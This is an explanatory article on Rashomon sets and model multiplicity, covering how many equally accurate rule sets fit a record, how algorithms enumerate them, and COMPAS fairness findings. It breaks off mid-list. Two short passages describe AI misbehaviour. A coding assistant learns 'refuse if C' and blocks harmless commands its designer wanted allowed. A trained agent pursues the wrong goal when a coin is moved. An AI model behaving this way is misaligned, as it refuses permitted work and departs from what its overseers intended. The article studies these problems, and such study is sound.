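# Equally accurate rule sets and the identification of a system's real constraints

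## What is the problem when many rule sets fit equally well?

A record of past decisions is rarely enough to identify the rule behind them. For many real data sets, a large number of models fit about equally well, and machine learning researchers call the full collection of these models a Rashomon set. Models in the set can agree on every recorded case and still give opposite answers on an unrecorded one. Statisticians first discussed this as a problem for explanation, because equally accurate equations can describe the same data in incompatible ways. Anyone who observes a system or a human expert to work out which actions are off limits faces the same problem.

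### A worked example

Consider a coding assistant that runs commands on a user's files and that either allows or refuses each command. Three yes-or-no features describe a command:

- A: the file is outside the project
- B: the command deletes something
- C: the user has not confirmed the command

Suppose B and C always coincide in the log of past decisions, because the user confirmed every command except the deletions. The assistant refused exactly the commands for which both held. Three features allow 2³ = 8 kinds of command, and the log covers four of them.

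| A | B | C | In the log | "Refuse if B" | "Refuse if C" | "Refuse if B and C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | allowed | allow | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | allowed | allow | allow | allow |
| no | yes | yes | refused | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | refused | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | absent | refuse | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | absent | refuse | allow | allow |
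| no | no | yes | absent | allow | refuse | allow |
| yes | no | yes | absent | allow | refuse | allow |

A complete yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each of the eight kinds. The log determines four of those answers and leaves the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 functions match it exactly.

Some of these functions are odd. Under one of them, the assistant refuses a confirmed deletion inside the project but allows the same deletion outside it. Rules without the word "not" cannot produce such patterns, because an additional feature can only change "allow" to "refuse". This leaves three possibilities for confirmed deletions: the assistant refuses none, only those outside the project, or all. The same three possibilities exist for unconfirmed commands that delete nothing. The two choices are independent, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 functions.

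Three of the nine need only one rule: "refuse if B", "refuse if C", and "refuse if B and C". Five need two rules, such as "refuse if B" together with "refuse if A and C". The last one, under which any two of the features are enough for a refusal, needs three rules.

The log contains no evidence favoring either one-rule candidate, but the two would affect the user differently. Under "refuse if B", the assistant never deletes a file, even when the user has confirmed the request. Under "refuse if C", it won't even read a file until the user confirms.

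### Basic terms

A *rule set* is an unordered collection of if-then rules that flags a case when at least one rule applies. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) uses the same form as the example, in which each rule joins one or more features with "and", no rule contains a negation, and a case that matches no rule gets the default answer. A *rule list* is an ordered list of rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. A *decision tree* asks one question at a time, and each answer leads to either another question or a decision.

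The choice of format affects how many candidates remain. Rule lists can express all 16 functions even without negation, because earlier rules can make exceptions to later ones. The odd function above becomes "if B and C, refuse; else if A, allow; else if B, refuse; else allow". Decision trees can also express all 16. Someone who reports nine candidates has therefore made an assumption about the form of the rule that did not come from the log.

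A *constraint* is a condition that forbids some states or actions, whatever reward they would bring. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions by a system or expert assumed to respect the constraint. Demonstrations often contain less information than the assistant's log, because an expert who respects a constraint never performs the forbidden action. If the log contained only the commands the assistant ran, it would cover two kinds of command instead of four, and 2⁶ = 64 functions would fit.

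The *loss* of a model measures how badly it fits. In the simplest version it is the share of recorded cases that the model gets wrong. Ciaperoni and colleagues add a penalty λ for every rule, so that shorter rule sets score better at equal accuracy. The *tolerance*, usually written ε, is the extra loss that a model may have and still count as equally good. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, define the *Rashomon set* relative to a class of models H, a loss L and a reference model h₀, normally the best one available:

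R = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε }

Every symbol in this definition represents a choice the analyst makes. In the file-command example, if the penalty λ is too small to outweigh a single mistake on the log, the Rashomon set consists of the three one-rule candidates at any tolerance below λ. Once the tolerance reaches λ, the set also includes the two-rule candidates.

*Model multiplicity* is the existence of several equally accurate models that differ in predictions, internal workings or other properties. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers and argued for a broad definition. Under their definition, models can be equally good on several performance measures at once, and they can differ in fairness, explanations or behaviour on unfamiliar data.

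### Where the name comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling* to describe the many different equations that reach about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses report the same facts about a death but tell very different stories about what happened.

The essay's main illustration is a regression in which the analyst wants the best five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman prints three such equations, and different variables matter in each. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could also produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights produced 32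 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that Breiman did not claim to have discovered the phenomenon. Breiman's essay quotes a 1989 statistics textbook that had already described it.

Philosophers of science had known for much longer about a more general version of this problem, called underdetermination, in which the available evidence supports several incompatible theories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the idea through John Stuart Mill, Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, and illustrates it with the infinitely many curves that pass through any finite set of points. It also distinguishes transient underdetermination, which further evidence could resolve, from the permanent kind, which no possible evidence could. The file commands are a transient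 case, since one confirmed deletion would eliminate some candidates.

### Measuring how far the good models disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of conflict among good models. Both compare the Rashomon set with a reference model h₀, typically the one that a developer would deploy. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one good model contradicts the reference model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single good model contradicts it. For n cases x₁, …, xₙ:

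ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and taking the maximum. Discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity, because the contradictions it counts must all come from one model, while those counted in ambiguity may come from a different model in each case.

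With "refuse if B" as the reference and the three one-rule candidates as the good models, both measures are 0 on the log, because all three candidates agree there. Over all eight kinds of command, "refuse if C" contradicts the reference on four, and "refuse if B and C" contradicts it on two, the confirmed deletions. Discrepancy uses the larger count, so it is 4/8, or 50%. Ambiguity is also 50%, because the two confirmed deletions are already among the four.

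The result depends on which candidate is the reference. If it is "refuse if B and C", each of the other two candidates contradicts it on two of the eight kinds of command, so discrepancy drops to 25% while ambiguity stays at 50%. Counting over all eight kinds also weights them equally, although in practice some may be common and others very rare.

Marx and colleagues define both measures on the training data. A developer who applied them to the assistant's log would correctly report zero ambiguity and zero discrepancy, but would still not know what the assistant does with a confirmed deletion. Low values on the logged cases don't limit how much the rule sets can conflict on other cases.

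### Which kinds of multiplicity threaten identification

A rule is *identifiable* when the evidence, under stated assumptions, excludes every alternative, except perhaps those that differ from it in harmless ways. Whether having many good models prevents identification depends on how the models differ. They may be different wordings of one function, match on the recorded data but differ elsewhere, or differ on the recorded data itself by less than the tolerance.

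Rule sets that differ only in wording are mostly harmless. Three features yield seven possible rules without negation, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rule sets. Of these, 56 reproduce the log, so the *Rashomon ratio* (the share of all models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set) is 44% with zero tolerance and no size penalty. But the 56 rule sets express only the nine functions counted earlier. For example, adding "refuse if A and B" to "refuse if B" changes no decision.

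On real data the redundancy can be much larger. In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) examined near-optimal decision trees for COMPAS, a widely used data set for predicting whether people released from prison will be arrested again within two years. The Rashomon set held 12,785 trees on average. Keeping one tree for each distinct function left 641, about one in twenty. A raw count of good models can therefore greatly overstate how much is in doubt.

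Logically equivalent rule sets are interchangeable for questions about what a system will decide, but their wording still matters for questions about how it reaches the decision. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two trees for the function "X1 and X2" that test the features in opposite orders. With complete information, the trees always agree. If X1 is missing and X2 is false, the tree that starts with X1 cannot proceed, while the tree that starts with X2 returns its answer immediately. A standard importance score also ranks the features differently in the two trees, although their order is arbitrary.

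The most serious obstacle is rules that agree on the record but disagree beyond it, as the three one-rule candidates for the assistant do. No number of additional log entries of the same sort would help, because B and C would still coincide. Testing on held-out data would not help either if the held-out cases came from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a shortcut in these terms, as a decision rule that performs well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change.

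A very similar problem occurs in robotics. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot policies that receive a spoken or written instruction together with a camera image. In the training data, an irrelevant visual cue accompanies the instructed task, so a policy can succeed by following the cue and ignoring the instruction. The study detects this by pairing cues with instructions they did not accompany in training. The equivalent test for the coding assistant would be to submit a confirmed deletion.

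Choosing the shortest rule to settle such ties can pick the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example. The intended rule accepts strings with a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training set includes only two such strings. A lookup table that lists these two can be shorter than the general rule. It fits the training set perfectly but rejects every longer string that it should accept. In the file example, a preference for fewer conditions would discard "refuse if B and C", which may well be what the designer intended.

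How much this matters also depends on why the features coincide. If the software requires confirmation for everything except deletions and offers no way to confirm a deletion, the four missing kinds of command cannot occur. The candidates are then equivalent in practice, at least until someone changes the software. If the features coincide only because of one user's habits, the next user may soon issue one of the missing kinds of command.

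The last possibility is that the rules disagree on the logged commands themselves. Suppose that the log holds 100 commands: 30 of each allowed kind, 38 unconfirmed deletions outside the project and 2 inside it. The rule "refuse if A and B" gets the last two wrong, so its loss is 2%. With a tolerance of 2% and no size penalty, it joins the Rashomon set, as do "refuse if A and C" and "refuse if A, B and C". This doubles the number of one-rule candidates, although the log contains direct evidence against the added rules. If the log has no errors, a tolerance of zero would be better. If some entries are wrong, two contrary cases may be too few to exclude a rule. Marx and colleagues recommend a positive tolerance for a related reason, which is that a model slightly worse on the training data may perform best in deployment.

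When two yes-or-no models differ on a case, one of them must be wrong about it, so the share of cases on which they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the reference model has error rate L(h₀) and a competing model's error rate can exceed it by at most the tolerance ε, the two differ on at most 2L(h₀) + ε of the recorded cases. This limit is just ε when the reference fits perfectly, and much larger when the reference is inaccurate.

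Even the best model is often inaccurate when the task is to predict people's behaviour. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it on over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, at least one linear model within that 1% contradicted the best one. Mata and colleagues found that the corresponding figures for short rule lists were 11% and 29% at the same tolerance. They also print two rule lists, with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9%, that disagree about 32.5% of the people in the data. One relies mainly on felony charges and the number of prior offences, the other on sex, age and any juvenile record.

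Classifiers can conflict even at a tolerance of zero. Marx and colleagues construct a data set of 100 points with two features, where the correct label is positive only when exactly one feature is present. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, with 25 errors each. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and ambiguity is 100%. Searching this Rashomon set for the true rule is futile because no linear classifier can represent it.

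### The predictive, the operative and the intended rule

Even a complete table of a system's decisions would leave some questions open, because "the rule" can refer to different things. A *predictive* rule correctly forecasts what the system will do in new cases. The *operative* rule is the one the system uses to reach its decisions. The *intended* rule is the one the designer wanted the system to follow, and it is called the *intended constraint* when it is a constraint. A rule that fits the record may be any of these or none of them.

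For the coding assistant, the designer's rule, the learned rule and the analyst's rule can easily differ. Suppose the designer meant "refuse if B and C", so that the assistant would block only unconfirmed deletions. In the training examples, as in the log, B and C always occurred together, and the assistant learned "refuse if C", which blocks every unconfirmed command. An analyst later reads the log and writes "refuse if B", which blocks every deletion. All three rules fit the log perfectly. Then a user confirms a deletion and the assistant carries it out. This refutes the analyst's rule but is consistent with the other two. Those two differ only on an unconfirmed command that deletes nothing, which the assistant refuses and the designer wanted it to allow.

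Such mismatches have occurred in trained systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same location during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Until then, "collect the coin" and "go to that spot" had predicted the agent's behaviour equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general condition goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in the training environment but different behaviour elsewhere.

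The three kinds of rule call for different evidence. Predictions can be checked against new cases, provided that these include combinations missing from the record. Behaviour alone cannot fully establish the operative rule, since two mechanisms may give the same answer every time. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses this aspect of Breiman's observation, that models with indistinguishable accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways. Observations of the system are evidence of the intended rule only to the extent that the designer succeeded in implementing it. Moving the coin revealed something about the agent, but it was the researchers who made known that they wanted the coin collected.

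## How are all the good rule sets found and counted?

The file-command example is small enough to solve by hand, because three features yield only seven possible rules and 128 rule sets. Fifty candidate rules yield 2⁵⁰ rule sets, about 10¹⁵, far too many to check one by one. Since 2022, researchers have published algorithms that find every good rule set, rule list or decision tree in a class without examining most of the bad ones. The reported counts depend heavily on the cutoff for "good". Some published cutoffs are so loose that a model can qualify even if it is less accurate than one that always gives the same answer.

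### Searching for rule sets

Ciaperoni and colleagues score a rule set S by its error plus a penalty for its length:

f(S) = error(S) + λ × (number of rules in S)

Here error(S) is the share of recorded cases that S gets wrong. The Rashomon set contains every rule set with f(S) ≤ θ, where the analyst chooses the threshold θ. Setting θ to the best achievable score plus a tolerance ε gives the usual definition.

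The program first mines candidate rules from the data by looking for combinations of features that occur together in enough records. Most experiments used only the 50 combinations that matched the most records. This greatly reduces the work but limits what the search can find. A constraint that applies only in rare situations may match too few records to become a candidate, and no later step can add it.

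The search then builds rule sets by adding one candidate at a time in a fixed order, so that it reaches each set by only one route. A rule set can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case that it flags wrongly, and a false negative is a case that it wrongly leaves unflagged. An additional rule may correct a false negative, but it can never correct a false positive, because a case stays flagged as long as at least one rule applies to it. The following quantity therefore cannot decrease as the set grows:

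b(S) = (share of false positives) + λ × (number of rules in S)

No set that the search builds from S can score below b(S), so if b(S) exceeds θ, the program discards S and all its extensions. Every extension has at least one more rule than S, so a "look-ahead" test also rules out the extensions if b(S) + λ exceeds θ.

In the earlier log of 100 file commands, with λ = 0.05, the best score is 0.05, for a single rule that makes no errors. A tolerance of 2% gives θ = 0.07. The rule "refuse if A" wrongly flags the 30 allowed commands outside the project, so b = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is above θ. If this rule comes first in the order, one check eliminates all 64 rule sets that contain it. The other six rules each qualify on their own, with scores of 0.05 or 0.07. Adding a second rule to any of them would raise the penalty alone to 0.10, which is also above θ. The program therefore finds the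 whole Rashomon set after scoring seven rule sets.

A third test limits the number of rules. Each rule adds a penalty of λ, so no member of the Rashomon set can have more than θ/λ rules. The test as Ciaperoni and colleagues print it counts the penalty for the existing rules twice, so taken literally it would discard even "refuse if B" in this example. The mistake is probably only in the text, because their program's counts matched those of a general-purpose constraint solver on four data sets.

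In that comparison, which used 30 candidate rules, the pruned search took less than 0.1 seconds on every data set. The constraint solver took between 2 and 27 seconds. A search without pruning took more than eight hours on three of the data sets, and on COMPAS it had not finished after twelve hours. The look-ahead test saved the most time. Without it, the program took 90% longer in a separate test on COMPAS.

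### Estimating the count without a full list

Pruning helps only when there are few good rule sets. Even a slight increase in θ can make the Rashomon set so large that listing it all takes too long. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that the task is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm can do this efficiently in every case, so they offer two ways to estimate the count and draw samples.

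The first method divides all possible rule sets at random into cells and counts the good ones in a single cell. To create the cells, the program picks a random group of candidate rules and separates the rule sets that contain an even number of them from those that contain an odd number. Each split halves the space, so k splits create 2ᵏ cells. If k is 10 and one cell contains 12 good rule sets, the estimate is 12 × 1,024 = 12,288. The program repeats this with new random splits and reports the median estimate. To draw a sample, it picks a good rule set at random from a random cell.

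The user of this method chooses an accuracy factor, such as 1.2, and a failure probability δ, and the estimate is guaranteed to be within that factor of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. The sampler similarly gives every good rule set nearly the same chance of selection. In the experiments, δ was 0.9, which guarantees an estimate within the chosen factor only one time in ten, but the actual estimates were much better. On a credit-scoring data set, the method estimated 2,810 rule sets when the true number was 2,807. It took 1.6 seconds, while the exact search took 0.07 seconds, so the method is worth using only when the threshold is high and the Rashomon set is large.

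The second method works through the candidate rules in blocks. After each block, it randomly selects a limited number of partial rule sets to keep and extends them with combinations from the next block. Multiplying the average number of extensions at each stage gives an estimate of the total. This is usually the fastest method on large problems, but its guarantee of near-uniform sampling holds only as the number of retained partial sets grows without limit. With practical settings, some rule sets may be arbitrarily more likely to be sampled than others, and the count has no guarantee. On voting data from the US Congress, the method estimated 289 rule sets instead of 364.

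A sample can be enough to describe the Rashomon set as a whole. In one COMPAS experiment with 2,003 good rule sets, samples of 400 gave almost the same range of importance for each feature as the full set. Samples are less useful for identifying the rule set a system follows, because even if that rule set is among the 2,003, a uniform sample of 400 has only a 20% chance of including it.

### Rule lists on the COMPAS data

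Mata and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for short rule lists by adapting CORELS, an algorithm that finds the single best rule list. Later rules in a list cannot change the decision of an earlier one, so any mistake a rule makes is permanent. The search adds up these mistakes for each unfinished list and abandons the list when the total exceeds the limit.

The experiment used the records of 6,489 people in the COMPAS data. Each list had at most two conditions, from a selection of 64, and a default answer. This allows roughly 64² × 2³ = 32,768 lists. The program produced 23,354 of them in 1,058 seconds. An earlier method, published by Satoshi Hara and Masakazu Ishihata in 2018, found 40 lists in 6,021 seconds.

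The new program thus produced about 22 lists per second, while the earlier method produced one every 150 seconds. But Hara and Ishihata's method runs a new optimization for each list and produces the lists in order of quality, so its 40 lists were the 40 best. The new program produces lists in whatever order it finds them. Someone who wants only a few of the best lists gets little benefit from the other 23,000.

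The complete collection is more useful for measuring disagreement. The 29% ambiguity and 11% discrepancy mentioned earlier, at a tolerance of 1%, come from it.

Good lists also differed in how they treated racial groups. Mata and colleagues measured the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of people for whom a list predicts another arrest, and the equal opportunity gap, which is the same difference among people the police did arrest again. Of the two conflicting lists described earlier, the one with 62.5% accuracy had a demographic parity gap of 8.3 percentage points and an equal opportunity gap of 6.1 points, and the one with 60.9% had gaps of 5.2 and 4.2 points. The smallest demographic parity gap in the Rashomon set was about 10 points at a tolerance of 1% and about 2 points at 7%.

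Part of that improvement may be trivial, because a list that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups. A loose tolerance brings in lists that treat groups similarly because they hardly distinguish between people.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also found large differences in fairness among COMPAS rule sets, by race and by sex, but they show them in charts without stating the ranges. For a Rashomon set of 1,409 rule sets, they compared men and women on four fairness measures. Samples of 10% reproduced the median and maximum of each measure well. The minimum varied more from sample to sample, which matters to anyone looking for the fairest model.

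### When a constant guess counts as a good model

Many of the 23,354 rule lists are less accurate than the phrase "good models" suggests. Mata and colleagues set no limit on the tolerance for this count, so it includes every list that their program did not remove as redundant or as relying on rules that apply too rarely. The best list misclassified 34.8% of people. Predicting "no" for everyone misclassifies 44.8%, exactly ten points more, so it counts as a good model once the tolerance reaches 10%.

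The count jumps at that point, from 5,679 lists at a tolerance of 9% to 11,446 at 10%. Many of the new lists are longer versions of the constant guess, such as "if X, no; else if Y, no; else no". There are 2,016 ways to choose X and Y from 64 conditions, and every choice gives the same predictions. Only about a quarter of the 23,354 lists were within the 9% tolerance, and some of these were barely better than the constant guess.

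The thresholds in the rule-set study are looser still. About 44.8% of the people in its COMPAS data were positive cases, which means that they were arrested again. The empty rule set flags nobody, so it gets these cases wrong and pays no penalty, for a score of 0.448. The four main thresholds on COMPAS were 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, so the empty rule set meets all of them. The published search never outputs it, so it does not add to the count. However, many rule sets that are less accurate than the empty one do qualify. With λ = 0.1, a rule set needs at least the following accuracy:

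| Threshold θ | 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 4 rules | 5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The empty rule set is 55.2% accurate. At θ = 0.5, every other member must be more accurate. At θ = 0.7, a single rule with 40% accuracy qualifies. At θ = 1.1, any single rule qualifies, even one that gets every case wrong. Any set of five rules that together flag everyone also qualifies, since its score is 0.552 + 0.5 = 1.052.

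Ciaperoni and colleagues chose these thresholds to obtain Rashomon sets of suitable sizes for testing their algorithms, and they leave predictive performance to future work. The large counts are reasonable for testing speed, but they are nearly meaningless as evidence of how many different rules explain the COMPAS data, because at high thresholds they mostly reflect how many short combinations of rules exist.

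Even the Rashomon set that the paper uses to illustrate "similar" accuracy ranges from 56% to 65%, and its least accurate members barely improve on the empty rule set. The paper also reports 21 good rule sets on COMPAS at θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, but this figure does not fit the stated settings because it would require rules with at least 80% accuracy.

A tolerance is easier to judge against the accuracy gap between the best model and a constant guess. For the COMPAS rule lists that gap is ten points, so a tolerance of 1% gives up a tenth of the best list's improvement over a constant guess. The 29% ambiguity at that tolerance is therefore much better evidence of competing explanations than the headline count of rule lists.

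### From rule lists to decision trees

Decision trees are harder to enumerate. With 20 yes-or-no features and up to four questions on each path, about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees are possible (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, 2026). In 2022, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, by Xin, Zhong and colleagues, presented TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to find all the good sparse trees on real data. Sparse trees have few leaves, the endpoints where a tree gives its answer. A tree's score is its error plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and the tree counts as good if its score is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest score. The tolerance is a percentage of the lowest score, whereas the rule-list study used a fixed number of points.

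TreeFARMS abandons an unfinished tree when its unavoidable mistakes and leaf penalties already exceed the threshold. Some mistakes are unavoidable because people with identical features can have different outcomes, and a tree gives them all the same prediction. The program also saves memory by storing each shared subtree once and grouping subtrees with equal scores.

On COMPAS, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees. If the best tree performs about as well as the best rule list of Mata and colleagues, it scores roughly 0.36 and the threshold is about 0.42. A constant guess would score 0.453, so it is probably excluded and does not explain the large count. But the tolerance would then allow ten extra leaves that do not improve accuracy, so many of the trees are likely to be versions of others with such leaves added. In a much smaller set of COMPAS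 trees, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues found that only about one in twenty represented a distinct function.

TreeFARMS users must choose a tolerance in advance, and a poor choice can yield a handful of trees or billions. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a program that produces the trees in order, starting with the best. For each possible first question, the program keeps a ranked list of subtrees for each answer and combines them as needed. Suppose the two best subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 on one side, and 0.10 and 0.32 on the other. The scores add, so the best combination scores 0.20, the next 0.42 and the one after that 0.50. The user can stop at any time, and the trees produced by then will be the best ones.

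In tests on 30 data sets, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. Arslan and colleagues also found that a short list of trees is often enough to identify the most important features. On 26 of 29 data sets, the top five features were nearly the same for the 100 best trees as for the 10,000 best. SORTeD still requires yes-or-no features, and the search becomes impractical for deep trees.

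PRAXIS is much faster but isn't guaranteed to find every good tree. To evaluate a question, it completes the tree on both sides with a fast approximate method. If the completed tree exceeds the threshold, PRAXIS drops the question. Every tree it returns is within the threshold, but it can miss a good tree if the fast method completes a branch badly.

Heile and colleagues compared the three algorithms on 24 data sets, with λ = 0.02, a tolerance of 3% and at most five questions on each path. Each run had a limit of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. These are four of the results:

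| Data set | Records | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 seconds | 365 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

SORTeD was slower than TreeFARMS on three of the four data sets on which TreeFARMS finished, but SORTeD also finished on 18 data sets on which TreeFARMS did not.

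On 22 data sets with a complete list of good trees for comparison, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of them on average, and on COMPAS it recovered all of them. Its running time per good tree provably grows only polynomially with the size of the data, the number of features and the depth, whereas the exact algorithms can take exponentially long per tree in the worst case. Recovering 98% of the good trees is more than enough for measuring disagreement or feature importance, but a rule that PRAXIS doesn't find may still be in the Rashomon set.

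Heile and colleagues prove a stronger result for a modified version of PRAXIS, which finds every simple rule list that meets the threshold and the depth limit. In a simple rule list, each question tests one feature, and at least one of the two answers leads directly to a decision. The normal version adds the estimated scores of both branches, so a poor estimate for the longer branch can eliminate a good list. The modified version drops a question only if the lower of the two scores, plus the penalty for one more leaf, exceeds the threshold. This never eliminates a qualifying list, because one branch is always a single leaf and the fast method never does worse than a single leaf. The output may also include other trees, and the weaker pruning makes the search slower.

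This guarantee does not cover all rule sets. In the file-command example, "refuse if B and C" can be written as the simple list "if not B, allow; else if not C, allow; else refuse". The function that refuses whenever any two of the three features are present cannot be written this way, because knowing whether one feature is present never settles the decision. PRAXIS may still find this function as an ordinary tree, but without the guarantee.

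All these algorithms need yes-or-no features, so someone must first convert quantities such as age into questions such as "is the person under 25?". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by considering every possible cutoff. Its algorithm uses the fact that nearby cutoffs produce similar results. Suppose the threshold is 75 and the best tree with a cutoff at age 30 scores 85, counting one point per mistake plus the leaf penalties. Moving the cutoff sends some people down a different branch, and each of them can change the best score by at most one point. If a new cutoff moves fewer than ten people, the best score must still be above 75, so the algorithm can skip that cutoff.

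On a bicycle-rental data set with 279 possible cutoffs, the exact version of ArborEnum took 23 minutes, SORTeD took about 63 times as long, and TreeFARMS did not finish. Two faster approximate versions of ArborEnum recovered at least 94.5% of the good trees on average on each of 20 data sets. A third, which makes its estimates from a small selection of cutoffs, recovered only 67% on one of those data sets. Another version starts with few cutoffs and gradually adds more, so the user can stop early.

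As Heile and colleagues added cutoffs in that version, most of the relevant features appeared early, but the number of cases with conflicting predictions took longer to level off. An analyst who uses only a few cutoffs may therefore underestimate how much the good models disagree. The analyst may also exclude the real rule, for example if a system refuses applicants under 21 and the only available age cutoffs are 18 and 25. ArborEnum can avoid this problem for trees, but a guarantee for rule lists remains future work.

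## Why are there so many good models, and does more data remove them?

Data sets have many good models for four main reasons: samples are small, outcomes are noisy, some features always occur together, and some kinds of case are never recorded. More data of the same kind eliminates rules that fit a small sample by luck, and it gradually averages out random errors. It does not separate features that always occur together or fill in the missing kinds of case.

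### The four causes

If a candidate rule for the coding assistant gives the wrong result for 2% of the commands users typically issue, it still has a 13% chance of matching a log of 100 commands perfectly (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 500 commands, the chance falls to about 0.004%.

With a positive tolerance, however, more data brings the Rashomon set closer to the *true Rashomon set* rather than reducing it to a single rule. The true set contains every model whose expected loss on new cases from the same source is within the tolerance. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a guarantee for any one fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1. If the model meets a cutoff on n sampled cases, it also meets a cutoff looser by t on the whole population, with probability at least 1 − e^(−2nt²). For t = 5%, this guaranteed probability is 39% with 100 cases and over 99% with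 1,000. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proves a related result about recovering the whole population set from a sample.

The number of good models can grow with the data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) treats every possible labelling of N records as a separate model and proves that the number of models within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with N. For example, if one labelling is perfect and the tolerance is 1%, there are 101 good labellings of 100 records and 20,101 of 200 records. The number of rule sets built from a fixed list of features cannot grow in this way.

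Outcomes are noisy when cases with identical recorded features turn out differently. Suppose that two rules for the assistant disagree on 2% of commands. In an error-free log, one such command eliminates one of the rules. If a random 20% of the entries are wrong, a single such command favors the wrong rule 20% of the time, and the majority of five favors it about 6% of the time. Collecting five takes about 250 entries on average.

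Sometimes what looks like noise comes from a feature that nobody recorded, such as whether a backup of the file exists. A longer log would not reveal this feature. *Position* (2026) separates the problem of gaps between the recorded features and what they stand for from the Rashomon effect, which concerns the choice among models once the features are fixed.

Features that always occur together can be harmless. Semenova, Rudin and Parr give the example of a linear model that includes age in years and age in days. The model can divide the weight between them in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction. In the assistant's log, the overlap between deletion and lack of confirmation is a problem, but a longer log may include a command that has one without the other. If users give such a command once in every 1,000, a log of 100 commands has about a 10% chance of including one, and a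 log needs about 3,000 commands for a 95% chance.

A record can also lack whole kinds of case. If every logged command involved text files, rule sets that differ only in how they treat databases will fit the log equally well. Only cases from outside the original source can fill such a gap. Researchers call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce models that are indistinguishable in validation but behave differently in deployment, a definition that *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) takes from a 2020 study by Alexander D'Amour and others. That study found that changing only the random seed could dramatically alter a model's behaviour in tasks such as medical imaging, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

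*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), a study of optimization in software engineering, concludes that variation in the form of good models is a property of the problem, and that researchers should measure this variation rather than try to fix it. This is too pessimistic when researchers can obtain the missing cases.

### Does a large Rashomon set make a simple model likely?

In the 2022 version of *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that if a large share of the models in a complex class are good, at least one simple model is probably good too. This share is the Rashomon ratio.

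The easiest version of the argument assumes that the simple models are a random sample of the complex class. If the Rashomon ratio is r and there are m simple models, the chance that none of them is good is about (1 − r)ᵐ. With 100,000 simple models and a ratio of 0.0053%, the chance that at least one is good is about 99%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. The ratios they measured are also far too small for this calculation. Across 38 data sets, the largest ratios for decision trees of depth seven were around 10⁻³⁷%, and at that size the formula would require over 10³⁹ simple models.

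A more realistic theorem replaces random sampling with two assumptions:

- Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ of it.
- The loss is smooth, so that changing a model by a distance δ changes its loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.

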